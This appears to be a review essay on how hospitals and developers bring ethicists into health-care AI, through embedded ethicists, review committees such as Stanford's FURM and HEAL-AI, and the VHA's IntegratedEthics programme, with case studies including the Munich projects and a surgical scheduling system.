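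Google's workshops are an example of an in-house service. A team leader or member requests a workshop, which takes a day or two. Because the workshop staff move from team to team, the workshops reached about 1,000 people in six years, far more than a single embedded ethicist could. But Lange and colleagues have no data on the teams that never asked. Teams that did ask tended to postpone if they were close to a big launch or short of resources, often when the discussion mattered most. A hospital that extends its clinical ethics consultation service to AI should expect the same problem if the service waits for requests.

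A committee can have the power to refuse a tool, which the other positions usually lack. HealthLeaders reports that an AI advisory committee at Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system in Connecticut, can recommend a tool for use, send it back for more work or decline it. HealthLeaders lists the committee's members as the chiefs of digital health, information, research information, data analytics and quality, a vice president for clinical applications, and experts who develop and implement AI tools, but names no ethicist. An ethicist on such a committee might have more influence over what reaches patients than one who sits with developers all year, although by the time the committee reviews a tool, it may be too late to change what the model predicts.

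Outside advisers are the easiest to hire and to ignore. Tigard complains that companies pay for expertise, receive recommendations and move on. A one-off consultation may be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a consent form explains how a hospital will use patients' recordings.

A hospital that buys finished software has no development team for an ethicist to join, so a seat on the committee that approves purchases makes more sense. A university or company building its own system would do better with an ethicist who joins the team or visits regularly, provided the ethicist starts before the team chooses its data and the outcome to predict.

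### Terms of appointment

Who pays the ethicist is the hardest term to settle. McLennan and colleagues expect public money to support pilot projects in universities. They think companies may resist paying at first but could be persuaded once they see that ethics work prevents expensive failures. The ethicist's job would then depend on saving the company money, which would make it uncomfortable to advise against a product.

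Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) address the conflict of interest more directly in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, which is about technology that helps older people to live at home, such as fall sensors and smart pillboxes. They argue that, ideally, a central body, an institution or a grant should fund the ethicist, rather than the design team or its industry partner. If the company does pay, it should hire the ethicist as a consultant under a contract that protects their independence, for example by allowing them to publish their findings. They admit that a central body would take considerable time and effort to set up. For now, most commercial projects will have to rely on the contract.

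The team must also agree who decides when the ethicist and the developers disagree. McLennan and colleagues offer two models. In the first, the lead developer has the final say, much as the doctor remains responsible after a clinical ethics consultation. In the second, the team shares decisions more evenly. Lunshof works under the first model, advising the scientists, who then decide. This model keeps responsibility clear, but it also allows what Moerenhout and colleagues call tokenism, in which designers disregard the ethicist's recommendations and still describe the product as ethical because an ethicist was involved.

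McLennan and colleagues want a process for handling disagreements but don't specify one. A reasonable minimum would require the lead developer to give written reasons for rejecting advice and allow the ethicist to take a serious objection to a named person outside the project. Without these rights, the ethicist depends entirely on goodwill, which tends to weaken near a deadline. The agreement should also say whether work continues while an objection is being considered.

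Embedded ethicists must protect trade secrets like everyone else on the team, but McLennan and colleagues also want them to report the main ethical issues, the reasoning behind each decision, and any remaining disagreements. A company could meet both demands by limiting what it may remove before publication. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) examines AI governance at one company, and its first author was also that company's AI governance officer. The company checked the manuscript only for proprietary or commercially sensitive information and could not edit or block the findings, including those about problems in carrying out the work. An ethicist's contract could include the same rule and add a deadline for the company's check.

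Developers need protection as well, especially if the ethicist plans to write about them. In the same study, participants gave informed consent, knew that the governance officer was also a researcher, and were told that refusing would not affect their jobs. A contract should also say what the ethicist will do if they learn that a system may be endangering patients, because a promise to keep everything confidential would leave them unable to warn anyone.

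### The dispute over closeness

People who favour embedding argue that an ethicist who reviews a project from outside arrives too late and understands too little. Two accounts support this view, both from people who work this way and believe in it. In the Wyss Institute's *A model of collaborative ethics to guide translational research*, the philosopher Julia Rijssenbeek says it is essential that ethicists become "actual members of project teams". *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology* reports that ethicists in a large research consortium found occasional check-ins were not enough.

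People who argue for distance often cite the view that ethicists should not belong to the same institute as the developers. The view comes from *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 20 German-speaking experts on AI in dementia care, only one of whom, a technology researcher, expressed it. That researcher wanted professional distance but also wanted ethicists to contribute constructively during a project rather than only judge its results afterwards. An ethicist employed by another university who attends every meeting would satisfy both conditions.

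Some of the dispute is about who employs the ethicist. An ethicist can work beside the developers every day while a university pays their salary, and a consultant who visits twice a year may badly need the next contract. But separate pay doesn't remove every reason to go along with a team. An ethicist who has spent three years on a project, likes the people and has co-written its papers will probably want it to succeed.

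The ethicists on 4D PICTURE, a European cancer project, have written about this risk. The project is building tools to help patients with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma choose between treatments. Some predict how a patient will fare under each treatment, and another draws on other patients' experiences to help people talk to their doctors. In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025) describe 13 ethical challenges they identified by working through the project's parts with its researchers.

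Being inside the project made their questions unusually specific. They asked whether a model should use a patient's postal code, and whether researchers need consent to analyse posts on online patient forums. They also noticed a problem with the map that shows patients the course of their care. Many prostate tumours grow slowly, so monitoring them can be better than treating them, but doctors tend to favour action. Bak and colleagues suggest that the map might first offer a choice between monitoring and treatment, and only then a choice of treatments, an idea unlikely to come from an outside reviewer with a list of principles.

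They also warn that an ethicist who works closely with one project may leave more fundamental questions unasked, such as those about the growing influence of large technology companies on healthcare. Research ethics committees have looked at privacy in one project after another but have no framework for judging the wider collaboration with industry, and an ethicist inside a single project could easily overlook it too. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the embedded ethicist "may not be fully independent" and that the work can become ethics washing, in which an organisation takes credit for ethics without changing its decisions. The warning is more convincing because one of them, Alena Buyx, also co-wrote the Munich proposal.

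Their list gives some support to both sides. The ethicists did raise questions beyond the design of the tools, including whether it is fair to compare costs between patients at all. They also added the environmental impact of storing and analysing data, which the original plan had left out, and noted that a prediction might confuse some patients more than it helped them. But they organised their review around the project's existing parts, and none of the 13 challenges is whether the tools should be built.

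Lange and colleagues describe the same difficulty at Google. Facilitators with strong technical backgrounds earned engineers' respect but sometimes accepted the engineers' view of the problem too readily. Those who challenged that view risked losing credibility. One facilitator called the solution "earning the right to push back". Ethicists who present ethics as good for the product also find it harder to argue against the product.

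An ethicist who works closely with the development team seems better placed to advise on how to build a system, but a more distant one seems better placed to judge whether to build it. One person will struggle to do both. Bak and colleagues suggest that an external ethicist could check an embedded ethicist's list of concerns. An organisation could go further and ask someone with no stake in the project whether it should go ahead, once before the work begins and again before release. This would cost much less than a full-time post, but it would achieve nothing if the organisation were unwilling to stop the project.

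### Who employed ethicists in 2025 and 2026

Hospital leaders have received only mild encouragement to hire ethicists for AI. In December 2025 the American College of Healthcare Executives (2025) advised them to "consider using an ethicist" for problems that AI might unintentionally cause. Some clinical ethicists have moved into AI work. Susannah Rose began as a clinical ethicist at the Cleveland Clinic, and her main funded research is now on evaluating and introducing AI in health systems, according to Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC). That research doesn't in itself give her a say over which systems a hospital uses.

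Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, that AI companies have been hiring philosophers at a faster rate. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each employed at least six by July 2026, according to *Від безробітних до затребуваних* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times article. Some of the demand comes from questions about AI itself, such as whether it could be conscious or suffer, and a philosopher hired to work on those questions may never have met a patient or read a medical record.

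The number of ethics staff is also a poor measure of their authority. Current staff at Google and Google DeepMind helped write the Google workshop study, so the company does employ people to do ethics. Their workshops encourage teams to question a project's goals and even drop some of them. But teams join voluntarily, the workshops are not a form of review, and each team makes its own decisions.

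OpenAI has relied on outside experts. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a council to advise on how its products affect people's emotions and mental health. The members it lists come from fields such as psychology, computing and public health, and it describes none as a bioethicist. Before the council formally began, some members had helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents whose teenager might be in distress. OpenAI also consults a network of more than 250 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. In February 2026, its *An update on our mental health-related work* described both groups as still involved, including in a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

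OpenAI has said openly that the council only advises and that the company remains responsible for its decisions. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations, though OpenAI had already told members that it meant to go ahead. The company later delayed the feature after its advisers objected, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, but it was also having trouble checking users' ages and had not given up the idea.

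## Working with a development team from proposal to release

Much of an embedded ethicist's work is ordinary research, such as interviewing people, reading, taking notes in meetings and checking data. The Munich group sets out this work in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, which draws on seven health AI projects that its members have joined since 2019:

- DR-AI, which built diagnostic tools for dermatology and radiology
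- INTERVENE, which used genetic and other health data to estimate people's risk of disease
- NEUROTECH, which develops neurotechnology for depression, pain and loss of working memory
- BIOMAP, which looked for biological markers to guide the treatment of two skin diseases, atopic dermatitis and psoriasis
- the Geriatronics Lighthouse Initiative, which develops robots to help older people live independently
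- METHAD, which built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals
- MedAIcine, which studies trust, bias and related problems in AI for medical imaging

The approach resembles an older framework, responsible research and innovation, in which scientists are expected to anticipate the effects of their work, involve the public and change course in response. Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* that fields such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology have long experience with work of this kind, while AI developers have mostly relied on voluntary principles. Responsible research and innovation describes a good research process, whereas embedded ethics puts a trained person inside one project to recommend what the team should do next. That person also has to learn about a particular workplace. Ethicists on a care robot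 project had to find out how nurses work, while those in genomics often spoke for society at large. The two approaches still overlap a good deal, and the Munich group borrowed at least one of its workshop methods from responsible innovation.

### What the ethicist hands over at each stage

While the team is designing the project and applying for funding, the ethicist learns what the project is for, reads the relevant ethics and social science, and works out who has a stake in the result. They then choose methods, write a plan for their own work and discuss it with the engineers and clinicians. The ethicist may have to repeat some of this once the funding arrives.

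The plan is probably the most useful thing to hand over at this point, because colleagues often expect the ethicist to do different work. In the Munich projects, technical staff often wanted the ethicist to act as an external advisory board and judge whether their research was ethical. An ethicist who agrees to this will have little time left to study the system. Refusing is easier if everyone has already seen a plan that lists what the ethicist will and won't do.

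During research and development, the ethicist follows the team's work, reports problems and agrees with the team on what to change. Recommendations need reasons that people from several professions can accept. One method for finding them is wide reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles, their judgements about particular cases and their background beliefs until these fit together. For example, a team that deleted data on patients' race to protect privacy might revise that practice after seeing that it reduced fairness. By the end of this stage, the team should have an overview of the project's ethical and social problems and a plan for dealing with any that could cause serious harm.

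In the last stage, the ethicist leads an evaluation of how the team dealt with those problems, makes sure that publications state the system's limits, and organises discussions with people outside the project. The ethicist also writes up the results with the engineers and doctors, and separately for other ethicists.

These were all research projects, so the Munich group's last stage ends in publication. A company or hospital must also decide whether to release the system to patients, and none of the Munich tools is designed for that decision. At a minimum, the ethicist should give the decision-makers a list of the unresolved problems, the changes the team agreed to but hasn't made, and the name of the person who accepted each remaining risk.

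The Munich group recommends at least one full-time post for the whole project. It advises teams that can't afford this to pick certain phases and narrow the range of topics.

### Early choices that are hard to reopen

A team that can pay for only part of an ethicist's time has good reason to use it at the beginning. *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained* (Bhardwaj and Faraj, 2025) describes how a Canadian hospital and a local developer built an AI system to schedule operations. The hospital wanted to waste less operating-room time by predicting how long each operation would take and ranking patients according to set rules. Bhardwaj and Faraj attended 23 design and coordination meetings, spent 82 hours shadowing the clerks who draw up the schedule, and held 36 formal interviews and 20 informal ones.

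Surgeons and the project's sponsors told the developers what scheduling involved. The clerks and nurses took no part in development, and one surgeon said of the clerks, "They just fill the slots." The developers therefore built a system that applied surgeons' priorities and administrators' waiting lists to existing data. They treated a patient's anxiety, readiness for surgery or difficulties at home as noise.

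The clerks did much more than fill slots. They used notes and recent cancellations to judge whether a patient was really ready. They knew which surgeons overbooked and which finished early. When rescheduling a cancelled operation, they considered whether the patient had travelled a long way or arranged childcare.

The system's definition of a cancellation affected which patients got priority. The hospital treats major emergencies, which sometimes displace planned operations, so the developers gave priority to patients whose operations the hospital had previously cancelled. But the system counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. A clerk recalled a man who had chartered a plane to reach the hospital, had his operation cancelled and got no priority, apparently because the cancellation came too early to count.

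The training data had problems too. Surgeons sometimes entered the code for a shorter procedure because it got them the equipment they wanted. One surgeon always booked two and a half hours for operations that took at least three and a half. Some specialties left preparation or anaesthesia out of the recorded time. A model trained on these records will partly learn the staff's booking habits, and if an operation runs longer than predicted, the next patient can lose their place.

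People in the design meetings also discovered that they disagreed about which patients should go first. Administrators cared most about waiting times, and a nurse manager asked whether a patient who had waited almost a year should go ahead of one with cancer. The clerks had been compromising between these demands for so long that others hadn't noticed the conflict.

Bhardwaj and Faraj call what happened "epistemic foreclosure", meaning that early decisions about what a system represents can exclude moral considerations before anyone has weighed them. Their evidence for this is good, since they watched both the design meetings and the daily work. But they didn't compare the clerks' schedules with the system's for fairness. Clerks may have favourites, and patients can't challenge a judgement that nobody writes down. People can at least criticise a written rule, and the developers could fix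 the cancellation rule by counting cancellations from the previous week. They would first need to hear about the man with the plane, though, and the people who knew about him weren't in the design meetings.

### Choosing among the nine tools

The Munich group describes nine tools, which fall into five groups according to the question they help to answer.

| Question | Tools | What the ethicist hands over |
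|---|---|---|
| What do people already know, and whom will the system affect? | Literature review; stakeholder analysis | A summary of known problems and a map of who wants what |
| How does the team make its choices? | Ethnographic observation; peer-to-peer interviews | Feedback on habits and values that the team takes for granted |
| What do people outside the team need or fear? | Focus groups; interviews with affected groups and outside experts | Objections, requirements and ideas for other uses |
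| Whom might the system serve badly? | Bias analysis | A short presentation on gaps in the data and missing variables |
| How will the findings reach people who can act on them? | Workshops; joint publications | Agreed changes and a public statement of the system's limits |

A literature review is the natural place to start, and works best when other people have already studied similar technology. The Munich group published its reviews for DR-AI and BIOMAP in dermatology journals, where doctors would see them. But a review won't reveal a problem peculiar to one hospital. To find such problems, the ethicist can do a stakeholder analysis, listing everyone who works on the project, might be affected by it or has an interest in the outcome, and looking for places where their interests diverge. On the scheduling project, this would probably have identified the clerks as stakeholders in the first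 week. The analysis only suggests possible problems, which the ethicist then has to check by watching or asking people.

Watching the team work is better for decisions that people make without noticing. The ethicist shadows team members, takes notes and later asks why they made particular choices. This takes a lot of time, so a small project might observe only one or two important steps, such as the choice of training data.

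Peer-to-peer interviews are better at uncovering values. The ethicist and a colleague discuss how the colleague came to the subject, how they organise their work, what pressures they face and what they think the work is for. In the robotics project, these interviews showed how engineers imagined healthcare and how this influenced the robots they designed. Colleagues may speak more freely to someone they trust, but they may also leave out what they assume the ethicist knows, or what they would rather not tell someone they work with.

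Focus groups suit technology that few people have used, because the ethicist can describe a concrete scenario and participants can respond to each other's reactions. Individual interviews allow more depth and are probably safer when people have competing interests. BIOMAP's ethicists interviewed patient representatives, researchers, data analysts and people from the pharmaceutical industry, some of whom might have said less in front of the others. The Munich group is using the results in policy recommendations.

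Any team whose model learns from patients' data should do a bias analysis. The ethicist and developers first check whether the data represent the patients the system is intended for, then look for relevant facts that the data leave out. If the developers overlook such a fact, they won't include a field for it on the screen, and a doctor who knows it can't enter it. When in doubt, the Munich group includes a variable, because it is easier to remove a useless one later than to discover that an important one is missing. This is sensible for a prototype, but every extra variable means collecting more information about patients, so the ethicist should weigh it against their privacy.

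Workshops are useful when several people have to decide together what to do about a finding. They last from two hours to several days, and their format depends on the problem. If a trained model already exists, the group can work through questions about its intended use and weaknesses. If people have different ideas of what they are building, making a rough version together may help. Joint publications reach engineers who don't read bioethics journals, but they usually come too late to change the system they describe.

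The Munich group advises against using the empirical methods without training in them. Someone who has studied only philosophy will therefore need help with interviews and observation, and most ethicists will need the developers' help to test a model for bias.

### What the tools produced

Anyone paying for this work needs to know whether it leads to design changes, which are documented changes to a system's purpose, data, model, interface or conditions of use. Some of the Munich projects made such changes, while others produced only documents or discussions.

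Ethical considerations changed the design of METHAD, an algorithm that recommends whether to start, continue or stop a treatment. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) present it as a proof of concept in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, they trained it on 69 published cases that had come before clinical ethics committees. The team looked for morally relevant facts that such an algorithm might omit and added them to the data and the input screen. For example, an algorithm that considered only how much longer a patient might live could recommend a treatment that left the patient in constant pain, so METHAD also considers quality of life after treatment. Other inputs include how much risk the patient will accept and whether there is an advance directive, a document stating what treatment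 the patient would want.

However, METHAD's ethicist built the system with two software engineers and a doctor. The project shows that asking about missing variables can improve a design, but not that an ethicist can persuade a separate team to add them.

MedAIcine's work on chest X-rays led to *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024), which studied models that learn only from X-rays of healthy people and then flag any image that looks unusual. A hospital could use one to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. If the training images include few people from some group, the model tends to wrongly flag more healthy people from that group. Meissen and colleagues trained 1,560 models on three large public collections of X-rays from US hospitals.

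They scored each group of patients based on how many false alarms the model raises in that group for a given rate of detecting disease in all patients. The score covers every possible alarm threshold, and higher is better. The table gives the gaps they found in images from a Boston hospital, where they counted patients up to 31 as young and those 61 and over as old.

| Comparison | Among | Gap in score |
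|---|---|---|
| Men above women | Young patients | 0.042 |
| Men above women | Old patients | 0.085 |
| Young above old | Men | 0.068 |
| Young above old | Women | 0.112 |

Together, these figures put old women about 0.15 below young men. A developer who compared only men with women, or only young with old, would have missed how poorly the model performed for old women.

Training on equal numbers of men and women did not close the gap in their scores in any of the three image collections. In one collection, men still scored 0.71 and women 0.60, and the fairest result came from training only on women. Each group's score rose almost linearly with its share of the training images, so a developer can measure performance at two mixtures and estimate which mixture would be fairest.

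The finding about old women comes from one hospital. In the other two collections, old patients scored higher than young ones when the training data contained equal numbers of each. But the problem persists with newer technology. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a newer, more general model on images from the same Boston hospital. The rate at which the model wrongly reported no disease differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

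Svenja Breuer, a social scientist on the project, helped plan the X-ray study and interpret its results, while an engineer ran the experiments. Neither could easily have done the study alone.

DR-AI's ethicists held workshops with the team, based partly on model cards, which are short documents stating what a model is for, how its makers tested it, who it works less well for and where it should not be used. The discussion helped shape the limitations section of *Transformer-based interpretable multi-modal data fusion for skin lesion classification* (Cheslerean-Boghiu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2023), and the team added a model card as an appendix. Theresa Willem, the project's embedded ethicist, was one of the paper's four authors.

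The model in that paper classifies skin lesions from a photograph combined with facts about the patient, such as age and whether the lesion has bled. In the limitations section, Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues warn that the model has no "none of the above" answer. If a doctor uses it on a condition that was not in its training data, it still returns one of the diagnoses it was trained on, and the patient may receive unnecessary treatment. The researchers left fixing this to future work.

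The limitations section also omits the model's result in a test on smartphone photographs, where it recognised only 39% of 71 squamous cell carcinomas, a type of skin cancer. Many patients would want to know this. Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues give the figure among their results, where it compares well with those of the five other models tested. An ethicist who helps to write a limitations section should read the results with a patient in mind, because a model that outperforms others may still not be accurate enough for clinical use.

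In NEUROTECH, the ethicists studied relations between neuroscientists and their patients and found that people lacked a clear understanding of what should happen when a brain implant trial ends. They recommended that trials have exit plans and identified who should help write them, but *Embedded Ethics in Practice* does not report a finished plan.

According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026), insurers can refuse to cover maintenance of implants from such trials because the devices are still experimental, and manufacturers may stop making parts or go out of business. If the battery then runs out, a patient may lose abilities that the implant had restored. Researchers in this field rarely discuss ethics in any depth. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025), a review of 66 studies of implants that adjust themselves to the patient's condition,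 found a dedicated assessment of ethics in only one. Ethical language in the others mostly confirmed that a committee had approved the study.

*Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed advice on exit plans. It recommends naming a person whom participants can contact if an implant stays in place after the trial. It also recommends that researchers revisit, several times during a study, the choice between keeping the device, switching it off and removing it, because participants may have trouble remembering what they heard at the start and their wishes may change.

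The care-robot project held focus groups with nursing students who had no experience of robots. When the researchers described robots under development, the students raised concerns and suggested uses that the team hadn't considered. The Munich group presents this as evidence that nurses can contribute to robot design, but doesn't report that the engineers adopted any of the suggestions. The same project did later produce a design change.

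### Four years with a robotics team

That design change took a long time and a lot of trust. From 2020 to 2024, ethicists, social scientists and lawyers worked with the makers of GARMI, a humanoid robot for emergency help, diagnosis, remote medical care and rehabilitation. The robotics side had 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Two robotics researchers were also full members of the ethics project, which paid them from its grant, and they helped its other members get to know the engineers.

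Breuer and colleagues say that trust grew out of small shared tasks. The ethicists accepted an invitation to share a stand at a robotics trade fair, where it was the only stand about social and ethical questions. People from all four fields taught a four-day course for 20 students and planned papers together while the students worked in groups. The doctoral students sympathised with each other over the strain of writing a thesis. These activities made larger projects and open criticism easier, though they didn't change the robot.

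The social scientists objected that the engineers gave care workers little chance to explain what nursing requires. The engineers said they wanted feedback, but mostly they tried to win acceptance by showing videos, assuring people that the robot was nothing to fear and having them operate a robot arm. The social scientists then arranged a workshop in which three robotics researchers and three nursing experts built LEGO models while discussing the future of robots in healthcare. This moved the conversation from technical details towards the values that should guide the design.

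People from several professions contributed to the later design change, a data recorder. The ethicists had been examining responsibility as a philosophical concept. The lawyers thought it more urgent to work out how anyone could be held accountable if the robot injured a patient. Investigators would need to reconstruct what had happened, so the engineers proposed recording the robot's actions. The social scientists led focus groups, and the team concluded from them that nurses and other non-engineers should also be able to understand the record. The team therefore added a tool that displays events visually, and it kept stored data to a minimum.

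Skerlj, Braun and colleagues (2023) published the result in *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics*. According to the TUM article *Robotics in nursing care*, the recorder can show, for instance, what happened in a rehabilitation session in a virtual and anonymous form. Of the results described here, it is the best example of an ethics project changing a system that others were building. The engineers came up with the recorder themselves after the lawyers gave them a problem they could solve. Ethicists may achieve more by bringing engineers a well-chosen problem than by bringing them a solution.

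Several things limited the ethicists' influence. They joined two years after the initiative began, when its aims were set and work on the first prototype was under way. Breuer and colleagues think there was still time to affect the design. But the largest joint study was about how to design such robots more responsibly, so it started from the assumption that somebody should build them.

Consulting the public was also harder than the team expected. When researchers described modest assistance robots, participants often talked instead about superintelligence or machines replacing nurses altogether. The social scientists found this interesting, but the engineers could use little of it. Groups of health professionals were more helpful, which suggests that a team with money for only a few sessions should start with people who know the work.

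Breuer and colleagues report that the engineers became more open to other people's concerns. They saw the greatest change in the robotics researchers who belonged to the ethics project and had learned to run focus groups. They were describing their own collaboration and had no similar robotics team without ethicists for comparison. Their account is still a reason to train a few engineers thoroughly instead of giving everyone an occasional talk.

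The doctoral students found it harder to fit in joint work as they progressed, because their universities expected results in their own subjects and gave little credit for anything else. An organisation that relies on junior researchers for this work should count it towards their degrees or promotion. Otherwise, the researchers may have to give it up just as colleagues have learned to trust them.

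## Holding regular discussions across professions

The care robot's data recorder came out of conversations between lawyers, engineers and social scientists. Multidisciplinary deliberation means scheduling such conversations, so that they depend less on luck. An organisation must first settle who takes part, what the group may decide, and what happens if people still disagree at the end. Hospitals can use several existing models, some of them much older than the AI tools.

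### Moral case deliberation, committees and IntegratedEthics

Moral case deliberation is a structured group discussion of one real case, led by a trained facilitator. Dutch hospitals have used it for many years. In a common version called the dilemma method, someone who faces the problem describes it, and the group words it as a choice between two actions, naming the harm each would do. The others ask questions until they can imagine being in the presenter's place. The group lists what everyone affected values, including people who aren't in the room, and looks for alternatives to the two actions. Each participant then says what they would do and why, before the group discusses their differences. The facilitator keeps the group to these steps but doesn't advise on the answer.

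A nurse could bring a case in which an AI alert went off after nine false alarms and the nurse finished giving out medicines before checking the patient. Developers would probably learn more about their alert from an hour discussing this case than from an accuracy figure. But the group has no power to change the software, and the case may be unusual. Most research on these discussions also relies on what participants say about them afterwards.

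A standing AI review committee can compare many tools and may be able to refuse one, as at Yale New Haven, but the documents it reviews often come from people who want its approval. An ethicist on the committee is one of many members and may hear little from people on the wards. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, combines special advisory and governance bodies with teaching on AI ethics and research into what patients think. In that research, patients worried about safety, cost and how the hospital would look after their data.

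The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) tried to connect discussions of single cases with decisions about the whole organisation. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *IntegratedEthics* (2007) reports that, in surveys, interviews and focus groups, people seldom described ethics committees as influential or well respected. The committees worked apart from other offices that dealt with ethical problems, and they reacted to cases instead of looking for causes. The resulting programme, also called IntegratedEthics, has three parts: consultation, prevention and leadership. It was a large undertaking, since the VHA was treating nearly six million patients a year when Fox, Bottrell and colleagues described the model in *IntegratedEthics* (2010).

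The Veterans Health Administration's *VHA Handbook 1004.06* (2009) sets out five steps for ethics consultation under the acronym CASES. The consultant clarifies the request, assembles the relevant information, synthesises it, explains the synthesis to the people involved, and supports the process afterwards. Consultants enter each case in a shared database.

The database makes prevention possible. Relias Media's *VHA model to bring ethics into "organizational mainstream"* reports that the records show trends across consultations. Kenneth Berkowitz of the VHA gives an example in Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation*. Intensive care staff might keep asking for help because they learn about patients' advance directives only a week or so into treatment. A consultant can help with each patient, but the hospital also needs to find out why staff learn about the directives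 so late.

The leadership part is for managers. According to an article in Health Progress, a journal of the Catholic Health Association, they should talk about ethics and show that it matters to them, make their expectations clear, explain the reasoning behind difficult decisions, and support the local ethics programme. Prevention depends on these duties, though they sound vague next to the five steps of a consultation. If several wards ask for advice because an AI tool keeps recommending that frail patients go home, somebody needs the authority to change the tool or stop using it.

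The VHA designed IntegratedEthics before hospitals used much AI, and these accounts come mostly from people who ran it, so they are better evidence of how the program works than of its effectiveness. But the design suits AI unusually well, because a flawed tool produces the same problem repeatedly. A hospital with the resources for only one arrangement should probably start with a committee that has the power to stop a purchase, which neither a case discussion nor a consultation can do. The hospital can hold a moral case deliberation when the committee gets stuck or when staff are upset about something a tool has done. Keeping a shared record of AI complaints and consultations takes little effort and would give the committee more to review than applications.

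### What Stanford's ethics step found

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, requires a FURM ("fair, useful and reliable models") assessment for every AI system proposed for use there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and reports on the first six tools assessed.

The assessment has three stages. In the first, the team defines the problem, simulates how useful the tool would be given the staff available to act on it, projects its costs, and looks for ethical problems. The second covers how to install the tool and who will own it. The third covers how to test and monitor it in use. Specialists lead the parts they know, so a financial analyst handles the costs and an ethicist handles the ethics.

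For the ethics part, the team interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes administrators and IT staff. The questions cover responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm and patients' autonomy. The team looks especially for "value collisions", where groups disagree about how the model should work or how staff should use it. The team then proposes changes or asks the developers to propose some.

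| Tool | An ethical concern the team raised | Had it advanced to implementation? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) | One aim was to miss fewer cases among patients who are not white men, but most of the patients it would cover are white | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | It was unclear who would act on the scores | No |
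| Preventing unplanned emergency visits by cancer patients | The model learned from patients who came to the emergency department, so it may favour people who readily seek care | No |
| Spotting a serious type of heart attack in the emergency department | Other patients might find it harder to get a heart tracing | No |
| Improving medical records and billing codes | Patients might face higher bills | Yes |
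| Identifying sepsis that patients develop in hospital | Nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting | No |

Some of these specific concerns would be hard to find with a general checklist. The concern about cancer patients resembles the flaw in the care-management algorithm, but someone noticed this one before the hospital used the tool.

It is harder to say whether the ethics step changed any decisions. Callahan and colleagues explain why three of the four other tools did not advance, and all the reasons concern money or the number of patients who would benefit. Both tools that went ahead had raised ethical concerns, and one of them, the billing tool, affects about 35,000 patients a year. The committee of hospital and medical school leaders that reviews the reports each month seems to favour tools whose ethical problems the hospital can monitor or fix by changing how staff work. So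 the ethics step mostly produces conditions for using a tool, which are useful if somebody enforces them.

The process is also slow for a hospital that receives many proposals. In 2024 the team had enough staff to finish one assessment a month while working on two at once, which implies that each took about two months. Callahan and colleagues defend the effort by citing an estimate that building a single model into a hospital's routine costs over $200,000.

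A separate group, HEAL-AI, has since taken over the ethics step. It is led by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anaesthetist and bioethics researcher. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes an assessment that a small team without much expertise in machine learning can finish in 30 days. The team interviews eight to ten people for each tool, holds a focus group of patients, and sends its draft report to the patients and a panel of AI ethics experts. The leaders' committee then receives the report and decides.

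HEAL-AI also coaches the people proposing a tool to make the strongest possible case for it. Coaching probably makes developers more willing to talk, but it fits awkwardly with advising the hospital on whether to refuse, which HEAL-AI says it sometimes does. Outsiders can check for themselves by reading the published reports. HEAL-AI's *Resources* includes three, on tools that draft radiology reports, summarise clinic visits, and help the hospital challenge insurers who refuse to pay. It also offers templates that a smaller hospital could adapt.

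### Patients and frontline staff as members

Patients are the people most often missing from these discussions. Ulizio and colleagues interviewed developers, clinicians and others in Houston, who reported that patients had little part in decisions about AI development. Clinicians and patient advocates in the study disagreed about whether hospitals should disclose their use of AI to patients. A committee of clinicians might have recorded agreement without realising that patients saw it differently.

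Stanford has gone further than most. HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes ten volunteers who joined in autumn 2024, were trained in the basics of AI and were paid for their time. Some have had long careers in computing, and others were new to the subject. Before discussing a tool, they receive a plain-English explanation of what it does, why its proposers want it and how well it performs. Four of them then talk it through on a video call with a moderator, and the whole panel can suggest changes to the draft report. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) refers to 14 recruits and monthly meetings, so the panel seems to have grown.

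HEAL-AI asks the panel questions that have no technical answer, such as how to divide a tool's errors between false alarms and missed cases. According to Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, patients have influenced decisions about alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood tests. After a year, Mello, Char and two of the patients wrote that the panel gives useful advice without slowing the assessments. They were describing their own project. The panel's members also came from an existing programme for patients who volunteer at the hospital, so they may be more confident and better informed than most patients. Even so, people who have spent weeks in hospital know things about its routines that its managers don't.

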